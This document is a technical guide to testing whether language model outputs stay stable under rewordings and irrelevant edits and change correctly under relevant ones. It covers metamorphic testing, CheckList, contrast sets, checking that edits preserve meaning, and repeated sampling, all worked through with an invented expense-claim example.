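# Measuring how language model outputs respond to changes in the prompt

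## What invariance and sensitivity tests ask of a language model

A language model's output depends on both the facts in the prompt and how they are worded, but for most purposes only the facts should matter. Invariance and sensitivity tests check whether this holds by running the model on a prompt and an edited version of it, then comparing the outputs. The model passes an invariance test if its output keeps the same meaning after an edit that should make no difference. It passes a sensitivity test if its output changes in the expected direction after an edit to a fact that the right answer depends on. Neither test requires access to the model's internals, so an outsider can run both on a commercial system.

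### From a prompt to a distribution over outputs

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the output ends. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. The output distribution is the set of probabilities of all the outputs a model could give to one prompt under fixed settings. For a yes-or-no question, nearly all the probability may sit on two outputs. For a paragraph of free text, it is spread over too many outputs to list, so a tester usually estimates the distribution by drawing samples.

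The setting that matters most here is temperature, written T. If token i has score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only "yes" and "no" are in play, with scores of 2 and 1. At T = 1 the probability of "yes" is about 73%. Lowering T to 0.5 raises it to 88%, and raising T to 2 lowers it to 62%. As T approaches zero the top-scoring token takes all the probability, and by convention a temperature of zero means that the software always picks that token. Even this does not guarantee identical outputs. As Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, point out, differences in hardware and implementation can still make the same prompt produce different responses.

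When a model draws its words at random, one output per prompt is weak evidence of whether an edit has an effect. If a model answers "yes" 70% of the time to both a prompt and a reworded version of it, the rewording has no effect, but single answers to the two prompts will still differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. These random differences are called sampling noise. Sampling noise can also hide a large effect. If an edit cuts the share of "yes" answers from 90% to 50%, single answers to the two prompts will still agree half the time.

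A system can look much less reliable when it is run repeatedly. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) cites an earlier benchmark of agents (models that carry out tasks by calling software tools) in which agents that succeeded on 60% of single runs could show only 25% consistency over several. Gupta ran each configuration only twice, which is enough to show that an agent sometimes fails but gives a poor estimate of how often it fails on any one task.

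### An expense claim and its three edits

From here on, we will use an invented example in which a company reimburses meals up to $50 with a receipt, and an employee claims a $42 dinner with a receipt.

| Version | Prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Policy: The company repays meals up to $50 with a receipt. Claim: Dinner at Bella Roma, $42, receipt attached. Does the policy cover this claim in full? Answer yes or no." | Yes |
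| Rewording | "Staff who hand in a receipt get back what they spent on a meal, to a maximum of $50. An employee claims $42 for dinner at Bella Roma and has attached the receipt. Do the rules cover the whole amount? Answer yes or no." | Yes |
| Different restaurant | The original, with "Harbour Grill" in place of "Bella Roma" | Yes |
| Higher price | The original, with "$62" in place of "$42" | No |

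Without the words "in full", the $62 claim would have two defensible answers, since the company might refuse it or pay the first $50.

The rewording is a wording change, which alters how the prompt is phrased but not what it says or what answer is right. The new restaurant name is an irrelevant change, an edit that alters or adds a fact that should not affect the answer. The new price is a relevant change, because the right answer depends on it. Whether an edit is relevant depends on the question as well as the edit. If the policy excluded Harbour Grill, the change of restaurant would be relevant. Zheng and colleagues give the example of replacing "The movie is good" with "The movie is excellent", which should not change a label of "positive". If the task were to predict a star rating, the same edit should change the answer.

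The size of an edit also doesn't determine whether the right answer should change. Changing $42 to $62 replaces one character but changes the right answer, while the rewording replaces most of the prompt and leaves the answer the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this point for classifiers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They show that building a distance measure that always places inputs with the same right label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Anyone who had such a measure could label a new input by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. In practice, someone has to decide what the right answer is for each edit.

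A model is over-sensitive when its output changes but should not, for instance when a new restaurant name turns "yes" into "no". It is under-sensitive when its output should change but does not, as when it still answers "yes" at $62. *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) observed that most earlier work on misleading inputs had looked only at over-sensitivity. Over-sensitivity still occurs. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) found that even minimal, uninformative context shifted the outputs of every model tested on a gender-inference task.

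### Why each test needs the other

A model that answers "yes" to everything gives the same answer to the original claim, the rewording and the claim from Harbour Grill, and it would pass any other invariance test of the same kind. A model that flips a fair coin also passes if the tester compares distributions of answers, because it answers "yes" half the time whatever the prompt. Only the price edit shows that these models ignore the prompt.

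In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) studied DynoNet, a dialogue model for a game in which two bots each hold a private list and chat to find the one entry the lists share. Rewordings that had hurt the performance of other dialogue models did not hurt DynoNet's, so it would have looked robust on an invariance test alone. Niu and Bansal then replaced every word in the bots' messages with random words, except the names of entities such as schools and companies. The bots completed the task 95% of the time, compared with 94% with normal messages. The rewordings had not hurt DynoNet's performance because it did not use the words they changed.

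A model can be both over-sensitive and under-sensitive, so the two failures are not opposite ends of one scale. Niu and Bansal also tested a model that gave technical support for the Ubuntu operating system, and scored its replies by how well their technical verbs matched those in human replies. Machine-made paraphrases of the conversation cut the score from 5.94 to 4.25 out of 100, so the model was over-sensitive. Negating the first verb of each message should have made the original human replies a bad match, but the score was 6.06, a difference from 5.94 that is within chance, so the model seems to have been under-sensitive too. The evidence for under-sensitivity is weaker, because the scores were very low to begin with and an unchanged match to a human reply does not prove that the output was unchanged.

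Improving either invariance or sensitivity can also damage the other. Tramèr and colleagues examined a classifier of handwritten digits with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no change to the pixels within a set limit could move it off the correct label. They then altered images within that limit until people saw a different digit. The classifier agreed with the people on 60% of the images altered by an automated method and on only 12% of those altered by hand. The guarantee had covered changes that should have changed the classifier's answer. The result does not by itself carry over to language models, but it is a good reason to rerun the sensitivity tests after training a model to ignore rewordings.

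A sensitivity test must also state which way the output should change. A model that answered "no" at $42 and "yes" at $62 would respond to the price every time, but always with the wrong answer. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) documents a milder case, in which the outputs of seven language models varied reliably from item to item, but this reliability was not evidence that they varied in the right way. A crude baseline that compared texts for literal similarity beat most of the models on the study's measure of agreement with a normative standard.

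For these reasons it is best to report invariance and sensitivity separately. The always-"yes" model scores 100% on invariance and 0% on sensitivity, and an average of 50% would make it look mediocre rather than useless. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports the two separately for models that score how well a caption fits an image. Its invariance measure is the average change in score when the caption is paraphrased. Its sensitivity measure is the share of cases in which the true caption outscores one with a wrong object, colour or number, where 50% is chance.

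### Metamorphic testing

The method comes from software engineering, where an oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is correct. Often no oracle is available. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. If the network is large, nobody can check by hand that the route is the shortest. But if every link runs in both directions, the shortest distance must be the same both ways, so the tester can swap the two ends and run the program again. If the distances differ, the program has a fault, and the tester doesn't need to know the true distance to find it. The paper calls the technique metamorphic because new test cases evolve from old ones.

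The rule that connects the outputs is a metamorphic relation. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, illustrates it with squaring, where negating a number should not change the result. Zheng and colleagues divide the procedure into four steps: the tester generates a source input, transforms it into a follow-up input, runs the system on both, and checks whether the outputs satisfy the relation. Satisfying the relation is necessary but not sufficient for correctness, since a model that wrongly answers "no" to both the original expense claim and its rewording also satisfies it. But a tester can use one relation to check any number of unlabelled inputs.

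A single violation proves a fault in the shortest-path program because the program returns the same distance each time. A language model samples its output from a distribution, so two outputs may differ when nothing is wrong, as the 42% figure above shows. The relation therefore has to hold between output distributions. For the expense claim, the probability of "yes" should be about equal for the original, the rewording and the new restaurant, and it should fall sharply at $62.

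Violations can be false alarms for other reasons too. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, applied 36 relations to three language models in about 560,000 tests. Terragni puts the average failure rate at 18%, and as high as 80% for individual relations. When the team examined 937 violations by hand, only about 62% were genuine. Some transformations had changed the meaning of the input, and some pairs of outputs differed although both were acceptable. If the examined cases were typical, real failures occurred in about 11% of tests. The models, which included GPT-4 and LLaMA 3, are now old, so the method's error rate should stay relevant longer than the models' failure rates.

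### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied these ideas to language processing through CheckList, a method that many testers still follow. It starts from a grid whose rows list capabilities, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and whose columns list three types of test.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers. In one set, three commercial sentiment classifiers failed at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", which should not be labelled negative. An invariance test applies an edit that should not change the prediction. Swapping place names in tweets about airlines changed the predictions of Google's classifier in 20.8% of cases. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a change only if the probability also moved by more than 0.1. A directional expectation test applies an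 edit with a known effect. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet, for example, should not make the sentiment more positive, but Google's scores rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases with negative additions like this. Invariance and directional expectation tests need no labelled data. All these figures are for classifiers from 2019 and 2020.

A classifier whose output never changes will pass some of CheckList's directional tests, such as those that require only that the output "should not become more positive". Other directional tests are stricter and require the output to change. In one, the tester takes two duplicate questions, changes a name in only one of them, and expects the classifier to stop calling them duplicates. Only the stricter tests count as sensitivity tests here, because a model that always says "yes" fails them but can pass the others.

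The expense claim can be used for all three types of test. Checking that the model answers "yes" to the original is a minimum functionality test, the rewording and the new restaurant are invariance tests, and the change to $62 is a strict directional test. The minimum functionality test is easy to forget, but the price edit is hard to interpret without it, because a model that wrongly answers "no" at $42 and again at $62 looks under-sensitive even though its second answer is correct. Passing all the tests proves little beyond the cases tried. Ribeiro and colleagues say the same of their fairness checks, where a pass meant only that a model was not unfair enough to fail such simple tests. A model that answers correctly at $42 and $62 may still go wrong at $51, or when the employee has lost the receipt.

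## Writing the changed prompts and checking what changed

A faulty edit can make the model appear faulty. If a "rewording" of the expense claim drops a condition from the policy, a different answer may be correct, but the test will count the change as over-sensitivity. Cho and colleagues found false alarms by hand, and edits that had changed the meaning were one of the two causes. To avoid such errors, the tester first writes down the effect that each edit should have, then produces the edits, checks them, and discards the failures before running the model.

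Testers should write their predictions before the run because it is easy to explain a result after seeing it. If the answer changed to "no" for Harbour Grill, a tester without a written prediction might decide that the model had reasonably assumed it was a bar. For each edit, the record should give the exact words that change, the type of edit and the right answer after the edit. Testers also have to discard edits before the run, since a tester who has seen the outputs will look hardest at the edits that gave awkward outputs.

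### What to edit

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) established the method of making small edits to facts that change the right answer. For each of ten language datasets, researchers who knew the dataset well, usually its creators, altered a few words in items from the test set. In a sentence about an astronaut's career, for instance, replacing "once" with "before" reversed the order of two events. A contrast set is a group of such edits to one original item.

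Models that were near the state of the art in 2020 lost between 4.6 and 25.7 points on the edited items. Gardner and colleagues also measured contrast consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edit right. On DROP, a reading dataset whose questions often require arithmetic, the model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and its consistency was 39%. Consistency figures are comparable only between sets of the same size. A model with an independent 80% chance of getting each item right would get both items in a pair right 64% of the time, but all items in a set of five right only 33% of the time.

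Edits to instructions change how the prompt asks for something. Kim, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, reworded commands for agents in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. Their variants of "put a book in sidetable" include a polite request, a statement of need and the question "is the book in the sidetable yet?" An agent that took the question literally would answer "no" instead of moving the book, so the question counts as a rewording only if the system's users phrase commands that way. Similarly, if the expense-claim prompt asks "Could you tell me whether the policy covers this claim?", a "yes" may mean only that the model can tell the user, not that the policy covers the claim.

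Added background, such as a sentence about when the restaurant opened, should be irrelevant to the question. A persona describes who is asking or what role the model should play. "You are an experienced accountant" should not affect whether the policy covers $42, but "You are a manager who bends the rules" suggests applying a different standard, so the right answer is no longer clear.

DROP is again a useful guide for changing the order of facts. Many of its questions ask which of two events happened first. Gardner and colleagues changed the order of the events in the question, their order in the passage, or their dates. Only changing the dates affects which event came first. The other two edits don't change the right answer, as long as the passage still gives the dates and doesn't rely on phrases such as "soon afterwards". Grouping all three edits under "order" would therefore mix invariance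 tests with a sensitivity test.

Typing errors and dialect are also wording changes, but they can be much larger or smaller than a tidy paraphrase. In *PARSE*, Lacalamita found that grammatical rewrites had minimal effects on outputs, while typing errors and dialect shifted them significantly. It helps to record the size of each edit, because a fair comparison will later need edits of matching size.

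### Ways of producing the edits

Templates take little effort and give the most control. A template is a sentence with slots, such as "put a [thing] in [place]". Kim and colleagues had a language model write alternatives for the template and for the object names separately, and then combined them. From 226 instructions they got 6,554 variants of 29 types, and for each variant they knew whether the action, the object or both had new wording. Bad grammar is a typical fault, as in "put a apple", which they avoided by generating four forms of every noun. Another is that one bad synonym can end up in many variants. The method also requires original prompts that already follow a template.

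Rules for synonyms and syntax work on a wider range of texts, because a program can search a text for words or structures that the rules cover. They give good control over the kind of change but often don't account for context. A synonym that fits one sentence may be wrong in the next, and technical terms often have no synonym.

A language model can paraphrase almost anything at little cost. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used one on 53,966 benchmark questions, too many to paraphrase by hand, and the model refused only 31 of them. The one-line prompt asked for five paraphrases that kept the original meaning and used no negations. A narrower prompt gives more control. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) asked for one kind of change at a time, such as a new order of clauses or a more formal tone. *When Does Confidence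 Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) included the useful line "Do not add facts or hints" in its prompt.

A paraphrasing prompt can also include instructions that change more than the wording. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) asked the paraphrasing model to keep the task the same but also to "improve clarity and structure". If the tested model then does better on the new version, the tester can't tell whether it reacted to different words or to a clearer prompt.

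Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, show how easily different types of edit end up under one label. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite 12,000 instructions with five strategies, twice each, and called all the results semantically equivalent:

| Strategy | What the rewriting model did | Type of edit in our terms |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Reorganised the sentences and replaced words | Wording change |
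| Added context | Inserted unrelated history, fiction or trivia | Irrelevant change |
| New style | Imitated a contract, an advertisement or casual chat | Wording change |
| Ambiguity | Added "roughly", "in some cases" or "if applicable" | Can change what the instruction asks for |
| Noise | Added typos, odd spacing and misplaced punctuation | Wording change, if still readable |

The ambiguity strategy is the problem because it changes what the instruction means. An instruction to write "roughly 100 words, if applicable" is looser than an instruction to write 100 words. The judge model scored all eleven answers against the original instruction, so a model could lose points for following the looser version. Xie and colleagues measured sensitivity by the spread of the eleven scores, which therefore includes some differences caused by the change in meaning.

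They checked that the five strategies changed prompts in different ways, but not that the changed prompts kept their meaning. To do this, they compared embeddings, the lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together, and found that the strategies moved prompts in different directions. Embedding distance is a poor check on meaning, as the results show. The ambiguous versions were closest to the originals, at about 0.07, and the noisy versions were farthest away, at about 0.36. A cut-off on distance would therefore have kept edits that made the task ambiguous and removed harmless typos.

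Writing the changes by hand takes the most time. Gardner and colleagues' experts needed one to three minutes per edit for most datasets, or about 17 to 50 hours per thousand, and about 15 minutes per edit for one that required grammatical diagrams. They argue that relevant changes are worth this time, because a program that could reliably change the right answer would usually have to be able to do the task already. Results from automatic rewrites of mathematics problems support this. *RePro* (2026) reports that the new reference answers from two earlier methods were correct about 90% of the time for easy problems but only 75–80% for hard ones. The expense claim is an exception because any price above $50 changes the answer, so a template can produce as many edits as we like.

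If human writers watch a model's outputs while they write, their edits drift towards that model's particular weaknesses. Gardner and colleagues therefore did not use models when writing edits, though they thought it acceptable to test a few early ones on a model to see which kinds were worth the effort.

### Synonyms and syntax in "Same Meaning, Different Scores"

A free paraphrase usually changes both the words and the structure of a sentence. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested the two kinds of change separately on three benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, SQuAD asks for answers that appear word for word in a Wikipedia passage, and AMEGA asks for free-text answers about clinical cases.

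Llama 3.3 70B changed the wording by rewriting whole items with synonyms. It was prompted to preserve the meaning and keep technical terms, and it had to return a list of every replacement along with the new text. For SQuAD, it also had to leave the answer in the passage unchanged.

To change the structure, the software first used a parser to find the subject, object and other parts of each main clause. It then used rules to determine which of eight transformations could apply. For example, a sentence could go from active to passive only if it had a subject and a direct object, the subject was not "it" and the main verb was not "have". The software picked one of the applicable transformations at random, and Llama rewrote the sentence, leaving embedded clauses unchanged.

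Kostić and colleagues ran 23 models on all three versions at a temperature of zero. The average losses were:

| Benchmark and measure | Loss with synonyms | Loss with new syntax |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy in percent | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD, word overlap with the right answer in percent | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA, points out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

The drop in MMLU scores with synonyms was highly significant for 22 of the 23 models. The models' ranking on MMLU barely changed, with rank correlations of 0.98 for synonyms and 0.99 for syntax, where 1 means an identical order. It changed more on SQuAD (0.93 and 0.87) and AMEGA (0.89 and 0.87). Kostić and colleagues conclude that the models depend more on surface wording than on an abstract grasp of language.

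This only follows if the new versions mean the same as the old ones, and the evidence for that is limited to the prompts, the list of replacements and the parsing rules. The paper reports no separate check of the finished items by people or by a second model. One of its examples suggests that such a check was necessary. The original question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the answer is "Hierarchy of needs". The synonym version changes the answer to "Ladder of necessities" and one of the wrong options from "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". Both original phrases are established terms in psychology, which the prompt had said to keep. A student could still work out the answer to the new version, but could no longer get it by recognising the term.

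So part of the 7.72-point loss probably comes from questions that became harder, but we can't tell how much without checking the items. On SQuAD, where the prompt protected the answer, synonym changes lowered scores only slightly more than syntax changes did. That fits the same explanation, although the two tasks differ in other ways.

The finding on model size also needs care, because some of the small models had little to lose on MMLU. Larger models lost more on that test, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss, but they tended to lose less on SQuAD and AMEGA. Guessing gets about 25% on a test with four options, and on the original questions the 1B version of Llama 3.2 scored 25.7% and the smallest Gemma 3 model scored 13.3%. Small losses from such low scores raise the correlation, but they aren't evidence that these models are robust.

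### Checking that the meaning survived

An entailment model estimates whether one text follows from another, and the tester should run it in both directions. Suppose a paraphrase of the policy omits the receipt requirement and reads "The company repays meals up to $50". The original follows from the paraphrase, because a company that repays all such meals also repays those with a receipt. The paraphrase does not follow from the original, and only the test in that direction reveals the missing condition. Faghih and colleagues required a score of at least 0.75 in both directions. Their texts were questions, which are neither true nor false, so the scores are harder to interpret than scores for statements like the policy.

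A second option is to use a language model as the judge. Faghih and colleagues first removed paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original question. GPT-4.1 mini then judged whether the original and the paraphrase could replace each other without adding or removing constraints. Pairs also had to pass the entailment test. Five annotators labelled about 1,250 of the pairs and agreed with the pipeline on 92.4% of those from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on up to 98% of those from other datasets. One weakness is that GPT-4.1 mini also wrote the paraphrases, and a model may miss its own mistakes.

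When Faghih and colleagues added GPT-5 as a second judge and kept only the paraphrases that both judges accepted, agreement on GSM8K rose to about 97.7%. They report that their conclusions held, which is clearly right for weaker models. The share of questions on which GPT-3.5's original answer differed from its most common answer across the paraphrases stayed at about 13%. However, that share fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 mini. The comparison isn't exact, because the stricter filter also left fewer paraphrases per question, but faulty paraphrases seem to account for a good part of the already small effect in these two models.

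A judge's prompt can be more specific than "Do these mean the same?" *German4All* (2025), a dataset of German paraphrases, had its judge rate separately how well each paraphrase preserved the content, whether it left out information and whether it added any. Separate ratings make it easier to notice when a mostly faithful paraphrase has dropped one condition. The judge's ratings still need to be checked against human labels. In *SPARTA* (2025), which tested paraphrases built to make models fail, the judge's main weakness was accepting too many pairs that people had rejected.

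Human annotators need an equally precise instruction. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) told its annotators to accept a pair only if the paraphrase did not add, remove or change key entities, relations, conditions or the intended answer. At least three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Kim and colleagues had three annotators judge 328 pairs before any agent had run, so the results could not influence them. All three accepted 88.1%. After reviewing the rest more closely, the team counted 97.3% of all pairs as faithful.

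All nine failures came from replacing words, for example "pot" with "saucepan". Object synonyms were also the edits that hurt the agents most. To check whether bad synonyms were the cause, Kim and colleagues gave the models the full list of objects and asked which one each synonym meant. The fine-tuned 7B models chose correctly nearly 80% of the time but typically completed fewer than 20% of the tasks with synonyms, so bad synonyms can't explain most of the gap. The team deliberately kept the nine failures in the benchmark to cover rare words such as "cackleberry" for an egg, but a tester who wants to count over-sensitivity should drop ambiguous replacements.

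### Reporting agreement

Raw agreement, the share of pairs on which two annotators give the same label, looks high whenever nearly every pair is good. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Suppose two annotators judge 100 pairs. Both accept 94, and each rejects three that the other accepts. Raw agreement is 94%. Each accepts 97% of the pairs, so chance agreement is 0.97² + 0.03², or about 94.2%, and kappa is about −0.03. The annotators agree that most pairs are fine, but they never reject the same pair. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing labels.

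Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, met this problem when about 98% of their ratings for paraphrase quality were 4 or 5 out of 5. They mixed in deliberately bad paraphrases, about 5% of the sample, and reported raw agreement of 0.90, a weighted kappa of 0.78 and an alpha of 0.84. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) similarly used questions with known answers to test whether annotators had understood the task. Planted items are good for catching careless annotators, but they inflate kappa. If we add five obviously bad pairs to the example above and both annotators reject them, kappa rises from −0.03 to 0.59, even though the annotators' judgements of the real pairs are the same. It is best to report kappa for the real pairs alone.

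An average rating is less useful than a failure count. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), three annotators rated how closely the prompts in each pair matched in the task they set. The average was 76 out of 100, which the paper calls highly equivalent. But the average could be the same if every pair differed slightly, or if about a quarter differed completely and the rest matched, and only the first case would make a fair invariance test.

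A good report gives the number of pairs, how the tester sampled them, the exact question, raw agreement and kappa, and the failures for each type of edit. The failure rate limits how small an effect the test can detect. If 3% of the edits are faulty, they could account for a flip rate of 2%. Romanou and colleagues can detect smaller effects, because their judge found that 99.8% of cases kept the crucial information. Finding no failures in 100 pairs is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%.

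Testers should also report how many edits they discarded, because strict filters tend to leave the milder paraphrases. For this reason, Faghih and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on the instability real users would encounter.

### Edits that pass the check but still mislead

A paraphrase can keep the meaning and make the question easier. Suppose a rewording of the expense claim adds "which is under the limit" after "$42". The original already implies this, so the edit passes a check for entailment in both directions, but it does the comparison for the model. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases by a language model may make questions easier by standardising the language, which could partly explain why their models handled them well. The effect can be large. *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (2026) reports that performance on Humanity's Last Exam,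 a benchmark of very hard questions, doubled after models rewrote and expanded the questions, even though it discarded every rewrite that a judge thought gave away more of the answer than the original. The checker should therefore compare meanings and also ask whether the edit completes a step that the model would otherwise have to take.

Checking only the answer can also miss a dropped condition. If the paraphrase omits "with a receipt", the policy still covers a $42 dinner with a receipt, so the answer is still "yes". But if the tester combines this paraphrase with an edit in which the employee has lost the receipt, the answer should be "no" under the original policy and "yes" under the paraphrase. The paraphrase therefore has to keep every condition, including those the current case satisfies.

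The opposite mistake is a "relevant" edit that leaves the right answer unchanged. Raising the price from $42 to $48 changes the deciding fact, but $48 is still within the limit, so "yes" is still correct. A tester who had marked the edit as relevant would wrongly call a model that keeps saying "yes" under-sensitive. The simplest safeguard is to have someone answer the edited prompt without seeing the original or the expected answer.

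Finally, an edit can change both the right answer and the difficulty. Suppose the new claim lists three dishes at $19, $21 and $22 instead of one dinner at $62. The right answer changes to "no", but the model now has to add. If it answers "yes", it may have ignored the prices or got the sum wrong. A control with dishes at $12, $14 and $16 is about equally hard because it also requires adding three prices, but the total is $42, so the right answer is "yes". Changes in difficulty alone can change scores a lot. In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026), edits meant to make questions harder cut accuracy by 15.3 points on average, and edits meant to make them easier raised it by 32.2 points.

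Gardner and colleagues checked for this by answering at least 100 original items and their edits from each of four datasets. Nobody answered edits they had written themselves. On film reviews, human scores fell by 0.4 points from the originals to the edits, while the model's fell by 9.6. On Quoref, which tests whether a reader can tell whom a phrase refers to, human scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so some of the model's loss there may come from the edited questions being harder.

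### The edits for the expense claim

The table adds to the three edits from the previous section. The original answer is "yes". Each edit starts from the original prompt, except the control in the last row, which belongs with the row above it.

| Edit | Type | Right answer | Check before the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full rewording | Wording change | Yes | Entailment both ways; a person confirms the limit, the receipt and "the whole amount" |
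| "Reply with one word, yes or no" as the instruction | Wording change | Yes | The model may still give the same two answers |
| The claim before the policy | Wording change | Yes | No word refers to something that has moved |
| "Harbour Grill" for "Bella Roma" | Irrelevant change | Yes | The policy has no rule about restaurants |
| "The restaurant opened in 2011" added | Irrelevant change | Yes | The sentence bears on no condition and gives no hint |
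| "You are an experienced accountant" added | Irrelevant change | Yes | The role brings no rules of its own |
| $48 for $42 | Irrelevant change | Yes | Someone answers the new prompt without seeing the expected answer |
| $62 for $42 | Relevant change | No | The same blind answer; nothing else differs |
| "Receipt lost" for "receipt attached" | Relevant change | No | The policy still requires a receipt |
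| A limit of $40 for $50 | Relevant change | No | The new limit appears wherever the policy mentions it |
| Dishes at $19, $21 and $22 for the $42 dinner | Relevant change, and harder | No | The sum is $62; run it only with the control below |
| Dishes at $12, $14 and $16 for the $42 dinner | Control for the row above | Yes | The sum is $42; the layout matches the row above |

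## Sampling repeated outputs

After the edits pass their checks, the tester runs each prompt many times. If the outputs from two prompts differ by more than chance would explain, and nothing else changed between the runs, the edit is the likely cause.

### Keeping the runs comparable

Every request should start a new session, because earlier messages in a conversation are part of the prompt. Otherwise, a "yes" to the $42 claim would be included in the prompt for the $62 claim. Memory features can also carry over earlier messages and should be off. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and comes before the user's message, must be identical for all versions, including any date the software inserts.

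Providers often offer a model under both a dated version name and a general name that points to the newest version. Only the dated name is safe for comparing prompts. If a tester uses the general name to run the original prompt in May and the reworded prompt in June, the outputs may come from two different models.

Even when the model name includes a date, the provider's hardware and software can change during a test. If all the outputs for the original prompt come before those for the reworded one, any such change will look like an effect of the rewording. The prompts should therefore be interleaved in rounds, each with one request per version in random order, so that any drift affects all versions about equally.

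For each output, the log should record the exact prompt, the model version, all sampling settings, the time, the full text and the reason the output ended. It should also keep individual results, because averages lose a lot of information. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a simulated example with 100 questions and five runs. The estimate of sampling noise from the averages of the five runs had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the results on each question.

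### Deployed temperature or zero

To learn how a deployed system behaves, the tester should use the temperature at which it runs. At temperature zero, a one-word answer shows only which option is more likely, even though one output per prompt may seem to be enough. Suppose the model says "yes" to the original expense claim 95% of the time and to the rewording 55% of the time. At temperature zero it says "yes" to both, which hides the large effect. If the shares are 51% and 49%, the answer flips, and a trivial effect looks like a complete reversal.

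*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In one example, the probability of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 1, the variance between the questions' expected scores is 1/12. At temperature 0, every expected score becomes 0 or 1, so the variance triples to 1/4. Lowering the temperature removes noise that could have been averaged away over repeated outputs, but it adds variance between questions that repeated outputs can't reduce. If the probabilities run from 1/3 to 1 instead, it also raises the average score from 67% to 75%.

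Wang found the same trade-off in real results. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the total variation was similar at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but more of it came from differences between questions at 0.2 and from sampling noise at 0.8. A temperature of zero is still the right choice for testing a system that runs at zero.

### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions, so a model's token scores depend slightly on how busy the server is. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one scores higher, and the texts differ from there on. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September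 2025, traces most of the variation between repeated outputs to this effect.

The AI company sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company then replaced the routines that caused the variation with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 outputs were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 outputs took 42 seconds instead of 26.

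A tester who runs an open model can now use such routines in SGLang, a program for serving models, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. Someone using a commercial service usually can't choose the routines or the batch size. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws, doesn't solve this because it controls the draws but not the rounding (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

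Hardware and number formats also affect how much repeated outputs vary. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that when the number of graphics processors varied, a measure of instability was about 5 to 11 times as high with the bfloat16 number format as with FP16. Both formats use 16 bits, but bfloat16 rounds more coarsely. Reasoning models were affected most, because a small difference in an early token can change the rest of the reasoning trace.

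Rounding also affects outputs above temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it significantly shifted token probabilities that were between 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly affected those near 0 or 1. In most tests this adds a little noise, which repeated outputs already include. It becomes a problem if one prompt runs at a busy hour and the other at a quiet one, which is another reason to interleave the prompts.

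### Reasoning models with few controls

Some providers fix the temperature of their reasoning models and offer no seed. The tester then has to sample repeatedly at the provider's setting, which is at least the one users get. If the provider lets users choose how much the model reasons, that choice should stay the same for all versions of the prompt. The log should also mark outputs that reached the length limit before giving an answer, because counting them as "no" would treat an unfinished output as a rejection of the claim.

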